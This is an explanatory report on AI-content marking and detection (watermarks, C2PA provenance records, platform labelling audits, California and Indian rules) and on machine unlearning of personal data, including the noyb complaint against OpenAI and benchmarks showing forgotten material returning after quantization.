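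Independent evidence is patchier. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) found no comprehensive study of the robustness of one newer family of schemes and called for common benchmarks. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) adds that surviving distortion and surviving regeneration by an AI model are separate questions. Regeneration creates a new picture with the same content, so a watermark that survives compression or blur may not survive regeneration. In a later revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues removed two image watermarks with only slight loss of quality, but called those results preliminary.

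The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) accepts that no single technique is good enough for most content that circulates online. It therefore calls for two layers in images, audio and video, a watermark and signed metadata. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the marks must withstand both typical processing, such as screenshots, and malicious removal. A weak watermark would meet the first requirement, but the second comes close to requiring a strong one, although the AI Act limits the duty to what is technically feasible.

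### Detectors for content without a mark

If a mark is missing, a detector can still look for signs of AI in the content itself. OpenAI released such a detector for text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was not accurate enough. Later that year, as Zhang and colleagues noted, the company was telling teachers that AI detectors did not work.

Zhang and colleagues also gave a reason to expect lasting trouble. With a watermark, the developer draws the key at random, so anyone can calculate how often the detector will flag text written without the key, whatever the writer's style. The error rate of a detector that relies on style depends on how people write, and researchers can only measure it on samples.

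The best detectors do well on recent samples. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and on the output of three recent models, and neither made an error. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still make no errors on 200 of them about 13% of the time. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) used general-purpose language models as detectors and found false positive rates near zero on 9,687 English documents known to be human-written, though the rate rose on newer text. These results are much better than those of 2023, so OpenAI's withdrawn tool is no longer good evidence that such detection cannot work.

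*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven AI-text detectors and gave Pangram an overall score of 0.982, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality.ai 0.897. Originality.ai caught more AI text than some rivals but also flagged more human text as AI.

The results are worse when people and machines share the writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". But GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and lower-confidence verdicts were also counted. A university that acts on "mixed" verdicts therefore accepts a much higher error rate, perhaps without knowing it.

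Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about which texts should count as AI-written. One benchmark in *Frontier models need only one text* counts a human text as AI prose after a model has changed as little as 2% of its words, while Pangram applies the label only above a certain amount of editing. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles. An earlier version of Pangram had labelled 500 of the articles AI, and GPTZero classed 108 of those as human. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison cannot show which product was right.

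*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) takes the opposite view from the optimistic tests, reporting that GPTZero's scores tend to rise with the share of academic vocabulary, both in a collection from 2013 to 2015 and in recent texts. The correlation is modest, about 0.26 in the older collection, and does not measure the error rate, but it gives scholars with a formal style some reason to worry.

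The EU code left this kind of detection optional. Its drafters wrote in June 2026 that such detectors "were not deemed mature enough" to meet the AI Act's quality requirements, a claim about how ready the technology was at that time. A provider would have to recognise pictures, sound and video, as well as text, from its own system after somebody had stripped the mark. Tests that separate human from AI writing in unedited English, even without errors, do not show that anyone can do this. Providers that offer such a detector anyway may restrict its results to verified experts until the state of the art improves.

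### What a legislator can ask for

Neither proof shows how many people will try to remove a mark. Suppose that 90 of every 100 AI-written passages reach their readers unedited, and that the detector catches 95% of those, the rate OpenAI reported for some 400-token texts. It will find about 86 of the 100 even if it misses every edited one. Surveys and samples could establish the share of unedited passages, which will differ between, say, product descriptions and propaganda.

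Zhang and colleagues list uses for weak watermarks. Developers can use them to keep AI text out of their training data, where hardly anyone has a motive to disguise it. Weak watermarks can also make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient, though they won't stop the most determined people. The theorem is about determined attackers, so it doesn't excuse a company from the much easier job of marking content for everyone else.

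The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the code by the end of July. Their signatures are good evidence that providers consider marking feasible, but it would be a mistake to treat them as a rebuttal of the theorem, which is compatible with a company watermarking a billion pictures. To cast doubt on the theorem's practical force, a developer would have to show a mark that skilled outsiders, with good judges of quality and plenty of time, had tried and failed to remove.

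Edelman and colleagues asked that regulation rest on "realistic assessments" of what watermarks can do. Regulators could follow that advice by listing the changes a mark must survive and setting a detection rate and a false positive rate for each. A provider can test a mark against screenshots and compression and publish the results. If the law instead requires a mark that survives every attempt to remove it, the provider will have good grounds for calling the requirement infeasible.

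## Provenance records that travel with images and video

Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and what edits people have made to it. It holds much more than an invisible watermark, which usually has room for only enough information to show whose model made a picture. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The group calls its records Content Credentials.

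Sceptics say that provenance records cannot survive screenshots, re-encoding and uploads. This claim about the file format is partly true. Sceptics also say that platforms cannot practically keep the records and show them to users. That claim is mostly about what companies choose to do, and tests since 2025 have mostly contradicted it.

### What a record contains and proves

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a photograph taken with a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes a list of statements, such as its model name, and adds a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if even one pixel changes. It then signs the whole list with a secret key and embeds the result in the picture file.

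To check the file, software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It also checks the signature and whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a list that C2PA maintains. If somebody has changed a pixel or the name of the camera, one of these checks fails. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new signed record that refers to the old one, so a file can carry its history. One field records whether a camera captured the content or an AI model generated it. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how a record can also mark the part of a picture that AI changed.

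A valid record proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture shows something real. A camera pointed at a screen showing a fake will sign the result as a real photograph, and the record will be valid. People can also make a real image look fake. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) describes doing this by feeding the image through an AI system that adds a watermark and changes nothing else. The same method should work with a signed record.

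*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a summary of a security study, concludes that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. In each case, someone may have a strong motive to forge a record. Labelling ordinary AI pictures on social media is a less demanding use, because most people who post them have no reason to forge a record.

A missing record proves nothing by itself. Many cameras and AI tools never attach one, and anyone can remove one in seconds.

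### Whether the format can survive

A screenshot is a new file that copies the visible pixels but not the original file's provenance record. Platforms also compress uploads to save space, which changes the data, so the hash in the record no longer matches even if the platform copies the record across.

OpenAI supports the standard but acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that uploads and downloads can remove metadata, and that resizing, screenshots and changes of file format can break it.

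A platform that compresses a picture can also sign a new record stating that it did so and referring to the original, so uploading a file need not destroy its provenance if the platform cooperates. The specification also allows a backup for files that have lost their records. Software can recognise the picture from a watermark, or from a fingerprint computed from its content, and look up the record in an online store. This could work even for a screenshot, as long as somebody has stored the record and the watermark or fingerprint is still readable.

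Sometimes the record disappears before any platform is involved. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that the download button in Sora, OpenAI's video app, kept the record, but right-clicking the same video and choosing "Save as" produced a file without one. OpenAI controlled both ways of saving the video, so the format's limits had little to do with this loss.

Platforms have a good reason to remove some metadata. TechNet (2024), a trade association for technology companies, pointed out that they delete locations and personal details from uploads to protect users. They don't have to delete everything, because C2PA's format lets software remove individual statements and note that it has done so. A platform could delete where a picture was taken and keep the statement that an AI model made it.

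### What platforms did with the records

In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried a C2PA record naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), all eight removed the record. Only YouTube labeled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that users had to click to see.

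One video is a small sample, and while TikTok and LinkedIn had promised to label video, Meta and Pinterest had promised to label only images. Still, the result was the same on every platform. Google replied that "adoption will take time", which is a claim that the work is unfinished rather than impossible.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, which a lack of common standards doesn't easily explain. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally, which would mean the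 missing step was displaying a label.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

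*AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, attributes the failures to differences in metadata formats. OpenAI and Google used different versions of the C2PA format, while Meta used an older, simpler metadata field that IPTC maintains. LinkedIn read C2PA records and ignored the older field, so it caught everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. That would produce roughly the 67% result if each generator had supplied a third of the items. Pinterest read the older field and OpenAI's records but could not interpret Google's. Instagram apparently read only the older field.

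These are compatibility problems, and engineers know how to fix them. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will. IPTC promotes these standards, so he may underestimate the work, but LinkedIn's results support him by showing that a large platform can recognise marked files from two rival companies on upload.

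The March test provides less evidence about whether platforms keep the records, because Indicator's published totals count labels, and a platform can read a record, show a label and then delete the record. Both of Indicator's audits also used files that nobody had tried to disguise.

At these labelling rates, a viewer can also conclude little from a missing label. Suppose that half of the pictures in a feed are AI-generated. If the platform labels 67% of those and none of the real ones, about a quarter of the unlabelled pictures are still AI-generated. At Instagram's rate of 14%, about 46% of the unlabelled pictures are AI-generated, which is close to the share in the whole feed.

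Membership of C2PA is a poor guide to a company's use of provenance records. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok took a seat on the steering committee in July. Meta already had a seat when Indicator found that Meta's AI site did not seem to attach C2PA records.

### OpenAI's second layer

On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced that images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API would carry Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark as well as a C2PA record. It also opened a trial web page where anyone can upload an image and check for both. In July it added audio, which gets only the watermark.

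The two layers fail in different circumstances. A screenshot of a ChatGPT picture doesn't carry the record, but the watermark is in the pixels and often survives ordinary handling, though perhaps not a deliberate attack. The checking service for developers reports the two results separately, as the sample output in OpenAI's *Content provenance* shows. A newsroom that finds only the watermark can therefore tell that OpenAI's tools produced the image, but it loses most of the detail in the record.

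This is a good answer to the objection that screenshots and uploads destroy the evidence, and it shows that a public detector for images was possible. When the *Post* ran its test seven months earlier, OpenAI had a detector for Sora's invisible marks but used it only internally. The company has been more cautious with its text detector, which the public still cannot use.

If the page finds neither mark, it gives no verdict. OpenAI lists several possible reasons, including an older image, an unsupported product, or compression that has damaged the watermark. The image may also come from another company, since the page looks only for OpenAI's marks. Google's other SynthID partners include Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*), so more content should carry this type of watermark. But a journalist with a picture of unknown origin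 still has to try one company's checker after another. IPTC notes that companies that signed the EU's code of practice have until 2 February 2027 to provide a common way to find the right checker.

Many of those checkers did not exist in August 2026. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* covers 243 tests run with the human rights group WITNESS. Seven of thirteen large providers appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator.

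Open-weight generators are a harder problem because, as with text, users can leave the marks out. On 2 December 2026 the French company Mistral, which publishes open models, announced C2PA records and watermarks for its products. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* says that marking is on by default in its Vibe app, while API customers have to turn it on. Mistral had also released watermarking software for anyone to use. The software makes marking easier for people who want to do it, but neither it nor a better record format or a tougher watermark would stop others from leaving the marks out. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* similarly says that OpenAI's measures have no effect on images from "less scrupulous sources".

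### California's division of the work

California gives different duties to different groups of companies. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers generators, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added platforms, sites that offer models for download, and makers of cameras and other recording devices. Some of the duties have a feasibility clause, which limits them to what is technically feasible.

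| Who | Main duty | Starts | Feasibility clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI generators with over 1 million monthly users | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio that is extremely hard to remove; offer a free detector | 2 August 2026 | For the mark |
| Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Detect standard records, show them, and not knowingly strip them | 1 January 2027 | Only for stripping |
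| Sites offering AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a generator that leaves out the required marks | 1 January 2027 | None |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Offer a hidden record and turn it on by default in new devices | 1 January 2028 | For the whole duty |

A screenshot removes a C2PA record, so the record alone would have difficulty meeting the standard for generators. The law therefore gives providers a reason to add a watermark. The rule for download sites is an attempt to cover open-weight models. It may keep unmarked generators off the large sites, but a user can still switch off the marking after downloading a model.

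The industry's objections changed along with the bills. In June 2024, TechNet opposed AB 3211, an earlier bill that later died in the state senate. It argued in *AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024) that it was "technically infeasible" for a platform to detect reliably what another company's AI tools had made. By March 2026, LinkedIn's results had disproved this for marked files that go straight from the generator to the platform. The claim was much stronger for unmarked files, and TechNet had reason to worry because AB 3211 would have required platforms to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find and label them. Assembly Bill 853 is easier to meet because it requires platforms to look only for records that follow a widely adopted standard.

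An early draft of the 2025 bill banned platforms from stripping records at all. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) shows the bill after the September amendments, which added "knowingly" and "to the extent technically feasible". The first change protects a platform that loses a record through a software bug, a risk that TechNet had raised in 2024. The second could let a platform argue that it has to compress uploads, but it would also have to explain why it couldn't sign a new record afterwards. Signing billions of uploads would cost something, but neither TechNet's letter on AB 3211 nor its later alert on the 2025 bill gives a figure. The ban covers only data that nobody could reasonably link to a particular user, so platforms may still delete locations and personal details.

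Camera makers got the most time to comply. CTA, the Consumer Technology Association, said its members expected compliance with the draft to range from "extremely costly to technologically infeasible". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) partly supported this, noting that some devices had embedded hidden data for years but that the technology for other kinds of recording was still developing. The bill's author accepted a two-year delay. By September, TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2025) acknowledged that the bill now referred to feasibility but called the camera requirements "commercially impractical", especially for equipment sold to businesses. Legislators could have asked for figures to support this claim about cost.

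### India's reliance on platforms

India published its rules on 10 February 2026 and brought them into force ten days later. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label synthetic content.

The October 2025 draft required a label to cover at least 10% of a picture's surface or play during the first 10% of an audio clip, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*. The final rules require only that content be "clearly and prominently labelled". The 10% rule was technically feasible, since software can easily draw a box over a tenth of a photograph. But the box would spoil the photograph, and WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) called the rule impractical for such content-wide use.

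The government also narrowed what counts as synthetic by adding exceptions, which WITNESS says include colour correction, noise reduction, transcription and formatting. Mondaq's *India's new deepfake regulation* links these exceptions to concerns from industry. The final rules' definition of synthetic content covers only sound and pictures, not text. This weakens a later complaint from CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies. Its *India's 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026) argued that compliance might be impossible because there is no standard technique for recognising AI-generated text.

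CCIA's other objections are stronger. Ten days is very little time to build a checking system for a large platform, and the final text added duties that were not in the draft, such as automatically blocking unlawful synthetic content. CCIA also says that companies further up the chain, such as data centres and model developers, often cannot see what users produce.

Checking what users declare is the hardest duty. A platform can read a file's C2PA record if it has one, but otherwise has to rely on detectors that look for signs of AI in the content, and WITNESS has found that these give inconsistent results across file types and contexts. The rules require metadata with a unique identifier, "to the extent technically feasible", but they do not define that phrase, specify an open standard or require a signature. One platform may therefore be unable to read another's metadata or tell whether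 somebody has altered it.

CTA had complained in California that lawmakers cannot demand compliance from companies that lack the technical access to provide it. The complaint fits India's rules better. A Californian platform has to read marks that the law requires large generators to attach, whereas an Indian platform may have to judge a file that arrived with no mark. WITNESS had asked the Indian government to spread the work by requiring developers to attach compatible marks when their systems create the content, but the final rules did not include this requirement.

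## Making a trained model forget

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint that ChatGPT had been giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI's 'hallucinations'*, identified the figure as noyb's founder, the lawyer Max Schrems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people make companies correct false data about them and often lets them have their data erased. By noyb's account, OpenAI told Schrems that it could not correct the date, and that it could keep the date out of ChatGPT's answers only by blocking everything else about him too.

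noyb largely accepted the technical claim. Its lawyer Maartje de Graaf said that companies were "currently unable" to make chatbots comply with EU law on personal data, and that they should therefore not use chatbots to produce such data. "The technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around," she said. The two sides disagreed mainly about what the law should require if the safeguard did not exist.

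OpenAI's answer makes sense if a model does not store a fact in one place where an engineer can change it, training a new model without the data costs too much, and a filter on the answers cannot remove one fact without also removing others.

The point about storage is largely right. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each building on all the earlier ones. A web page processed early in training therefore affects every later step, and nobody has an efficient way to calculate that effect and subtract it. Engineers can edit a model to change its answer to a particular question, but *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points to evidence that the old information can remain in the parameters.

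### What counts as forgetting

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its developer had never used certain data. Bourtoule and colleagues define this strictly. Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset that includes one person's records and then unlearns them. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so the same procedure can produce slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if training and then unlearning would produce each possible model with the same probability as training without the records. Retraining from scratch without the records meets this standard automatically.

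Approximate unlearning requires only that the two ranges be close. In a common version, every set T of possible models must satisfy

Pr[unlearned model is in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in T] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

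*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly all the methods with such a proof were developed for simpler models that sort things into categories, and that they do not carry over directly to chatbots. Research on language models often uses "approximate unlearning" more loosely, to mean extra training that makes unwanted text less likely but guarantees nothing, so only testing can show how well it works.

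An output filter blocks certain answers without changing the model. A filter that blocks every answer containing "Max Schrems" would block information about his career as well as his birthday, and about anyone who shares his name. A filter that looks for his name near a date of birth would be much narrower, although it might miss an answer that gave only his age. Developers can also use another AI model to check answers, with varying precision. OpenAI's all-or-nothing choice therefore applied to crude filters, but not to all filters.

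### The cost of training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for exact unlearning by dividing the training data into shards and training one model on each. The models exchange no information during training, and the system combines their answers, for example by majority vote. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, that means retraining on 5% of the data.

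The saving shrinks quickly when the developer handles several requests together. A given shard escapes one random deletion with probability 19/20, and escapes K of them with probability (19/20)^K. With S shards, the expected share of the data to retrain on is therefore about

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards, 20 deletions affect on average 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, of the shards, which is about 13. With 60 deletions the share is 95%, so the developer would save little over retraining from scratch. Handling 20 requests one at a time would be worse than batching them, because each would take 5% of a full training run, and 20 of them add up to a complete one.

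The developer can reduce retraining a little by feeding in each shard's data in slices, saving the model before each new slice, and restarting from the last copy saved before the deleted record was used. On average, this saves at most a third of the work. With 50 slices per shard, one deletion takes about 3.4% of the work of a full training run instead of 5%.

The results depended heavily on the task. On shopping records, with 20 shards and 50 slices, unlearning eight records was 4.6 times faster than full retraining and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, handling 39 deletions was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photographs for which the right label was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19 points because each model had seen too few examples of each kind of object. Starting from a model already trained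 on public images reduced the accuracy loss to under one point in a test with ten shards, but it left no quick way to unlearn any of the public images.

Bourtoule and colleagues expected few deletion requests, perhaps one for every million records. But at that rate, a collection of a billion documents would receive a thousand requests, which would almost certainly affect all 20 shards. A developer also has to choose this design before training. Bogen and colleagues note that developers cannot add it to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, and that the methods remain very expensive for models of that size.

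The claim that retraining costs too much is strong if the developer must act on each request within the GDPR's usual limit of one month, but weaker if the person can wait for the next model. A company that is going to train a new model anyway has to pay only for finding the data and leaving them out. Finding them is also hard, because web pages are not sorted by the people they mention. Bogen and colleagues ask, for example, whether a request to delete someone's photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures with the person in the background.

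### Whether forgotten material comes back

To build TOFU, one of the first benchmarks for unlearning in language models, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained models on this material, tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and compared the results with models that had never been trained on those authors. None of the four methods they tried made the models forget effectively. Removing some authors also tended to damage the models' knowledge of the others.

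*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on models with about seven billion parameters, using real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. The table gives some of the news results, scored by how closely the model's output matched the true text or answer.

| Model | Reproducing the articles | Answering questions about them | Answering questions about other articles it should remember |
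|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Trained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Negative preference optimization, with practice on the other articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |

An ideal method would match the second row. Gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run in reverse, made the model forget everything. Negative preference optimization, which treats the articles as examples of bad output, almost stopped the model from copying them, but it could still answer most questions about them. The task vector method, which subtracts the change that extra training on the articles would make to the parameters, achieved almost nothing.

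Forgetting too thoroughly can also harm privacy. If a model is unusually bad at predicting one patient's record, an attacker can infer that the record was once in the training data, and so perhaps that the patient had the disease. Only one of the eight methods avoided severe leakage of this kind. When Lee and colleagues made four successive requests to forget, the models kept getting worse on the articles they were supposed to remember.

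Later in 2024, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that unlearned material could return without anyone trying to recover it. Developers often make a model cheaper to run by quantizing it, which means rounding each parameter to one of a limited set of values (16 for four-bit rounding, 256 for eight-bit). Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a parameter from 0.31 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so the change disappears. More generally, according to *QUAIL* (2026), rounding largely cancels the unlearning if most parameters have moved by less than half the gap between permitted values. Eight-bit rounding, which is finer, left the forgetting mostly intact.

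*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that, on the MUSE news articles, unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge on average, and about 54% after four-bit rounding. Rounding cannot teach a model anything new, so the models must have kept more than the first figure suggested. However, some of the rise may be the return of a general guessing ability that unlearning had damaged. In the table above, even the model that never saw the articles scored about half as high as the original on questions about them.

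Other tests deliberately try to recover the material. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes an easy way to do this. Many tests make the model choose the most likely next word every time, but facts that seem to be gone can reappear when it chooses with some randomness, as chatbots usually do. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) instead gave unlearned versions of Llama 2 further training on the TOFU facts. Models unlearned with older methods regained the facts quickly. A new method slowed this down but was still not as good as retraining. The comparison with retraining is essential because any model can learn a fact it is trained on. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore counts such recovery as evidence of leftover knowledge only when it is consistently faster than in a model that never had the data.

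The rounding problem now looks like a weakness of particular methods. After four-bit rounding, the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) scored 5.8 for reproducing the MUSE news articles and 28.8 for answering questions about them. Both scores are lower than Lee and colleagues found for a model that had never seen the articles. *KUDA* (2026) reports similar resistance for another method, though the model lost some general usefulness, which rounding alone may have caused. Each method's developers ran their own tests, and an attack they did not try may still work. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) notes that methods which adjust the whole model still often damage its other abilities.

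*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (October 2026) fairly summarizes the field when it says that current methods are not yet suitable for large-scale use but show that erasing personal data from a model is possible in principle. This counts against the claim that nobody could ever build unlearning, though it supports the weaker claim that unlearning is not ready yet.

Outsiders would have trouble checking either claim for a commercial chatbot. The best test is to compare the model with one trained without the data it was meant to forget, but *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that outside auditors have no access to the proprietary data they would need to train that second model. Even with the guarantee from training in shards, outsiders have to trust that the developer actually did the retraining.

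### Removing data or suppressing answers

Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue that people use "unlearning" for two aims: removing the effect of certain data from a model and keeping certain content out of its answers. Achieving one aim does not achieve the other.

Their best example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. The training data included no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs from places like Disney World. The model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked for one. Something similar can happen with personal data. Even if a developer removes every record about a man's health, the model might still guess his illness correctly from his age and address, because it has learned about similar people.

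Suppression has the opposite gap, because the information stays in the model and may come out in answer to an unexpected question. A filter may also need its own copy of whatever it blocks. Suppression is still good enough for some purposes. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from people in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. However, hiding data from users does not answer a person's objection that a company used their data without consent.

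The distinction matters for Schrems's birthday. His complaint treated the false date as a hallucination, the industry's word for something a model makes up. If the model made up the date, there may have been no document containing it, and a new model trained without any pages about Schrems could have produced another wrong date. Retraining, the most expensive remedy, might therefore have failed where a well-designed filter would have worked. Several of the authors work for Google or Microsoft, which have reason to prefer filters to retraining, but their argument is sound on this point.

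### Leaving the data out beforehand

A developer can also remove data before training, which avoids having to find what the model learned from it in the parameters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They filtered the training data in different ways and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

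Their pipeline first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. About 8% of the documents in the main training set did. A small AI model could then read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. This check used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the check and discarded every flagged document.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about the filtered subject, they did no better than chance when they judged each answer separately, and somewhat better when they could compare the options. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the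 knowledge after training.

Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information in the prompt. A method that suppresses knowledge after training helped prevent this, but no combination of methods withstood both further training and dangerous information in the prompt together. The models were also small, and the researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts. They think filtering works better for precise knowledge that comes from few documents than for general tendencies such as rudeness.

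A private person's details are often that kind of knowledge, so the result is encouraging for privacy. But O'Brien and colleagues knew what they wanted to leave out before they began, whereas most people discover what a chatbot says about them only after its release. If they ask for their details to be removed, filtering can keep those details out of the next model, but it can't remove them from the current one or from copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

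### What regulators have ordered

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and can therefore fall under the GDPR. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to show that the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. The tests of whether material comes back are relevant evidence of that chance.

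The board also listed what regulators may do if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully. They can order it to erase the data concerned or, if that is not possible and the order is proportionate, to erase the whole dataset or even the model. This changes the incentives. A developer who proves that it cannot remove one part might strengthen the case for removing everything. (Some privacy laws do make allowances for disproportionate effort, which a later section discusses.)

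American regulators have already ordered companies to delete whole models. In 2021 a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photographs. In 2022 another FTC settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had unlawfully collected from children. Bogen and colleagues call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. It requires no unlearning, but deleting a model that hundreds of millions of people use would be a drastic way to correct one false birthday.

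As far as noyb's records show, no ruling has settled whether OpenAI's reply to Schrems was a valid defence. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, two months before the complaint. As the Cross-Border Data Forum explains, this brought the company under a rule that gives the lead in cross-border cases to the regulator where a company has its main EU establishment. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, shows that the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that the case was not its alone to handle, and that an Irish complaints unit took it up in January 2025. The log still listed the case as pending about 19 months after the filing.

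In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, after ChatGPT falsely said a man had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model to eliminate such errors. That case also went to Ireland, and noyb still listed it as pending ten months after the filing.

### What OpenAI offers now

OpenAI now has a procedure for people who want ChatGPT to stop giving out information about them. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone can apply, with or without an account, if the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. Applicants must send links to the chats in which it appeared, reasons for removing it, and proof of identity. The company then weighs their privacy against other interests, such as freedom of expression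 and the public's interest in the information, and may refuse.

This is suppression, because OpenAI promises to keep the information out of ChatGPT's responses and does not mention in its instructions removing anything from the model, retraining it, or replacing a false statement with a true one. If ChatGPT gets a person's birthday wrong, saying nothing may be nearly as good as correcting it. Silence is a poorer substitute for correction when ChatGPT gets a doctor's qualifications wrong, because patients may well want to ask about them.

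The procedure casts doubt on the claim that OpenAI could block the date only by blocking everything about Schrems. Applicants specify what they want removed, such as an email address, a phone number or a particular web address, which would make little sense if the company could only block everything about a person. This is an inference, because OpenAI does not explain how the blocking works. Someone whose request has succeeded could easily test it by asking ChatGPT for the blocked detail in several ways, and then asking about other parts of their life.

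The person concerned has to do much of the work. A chatbot can produce a different error each time, and people can report only the errors that someone has seen. OpenAI says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts", so an applicant may have to prove that something never happened. Schrems had also wanted to know where the false date came from, and blocking the date does not reveal its source.

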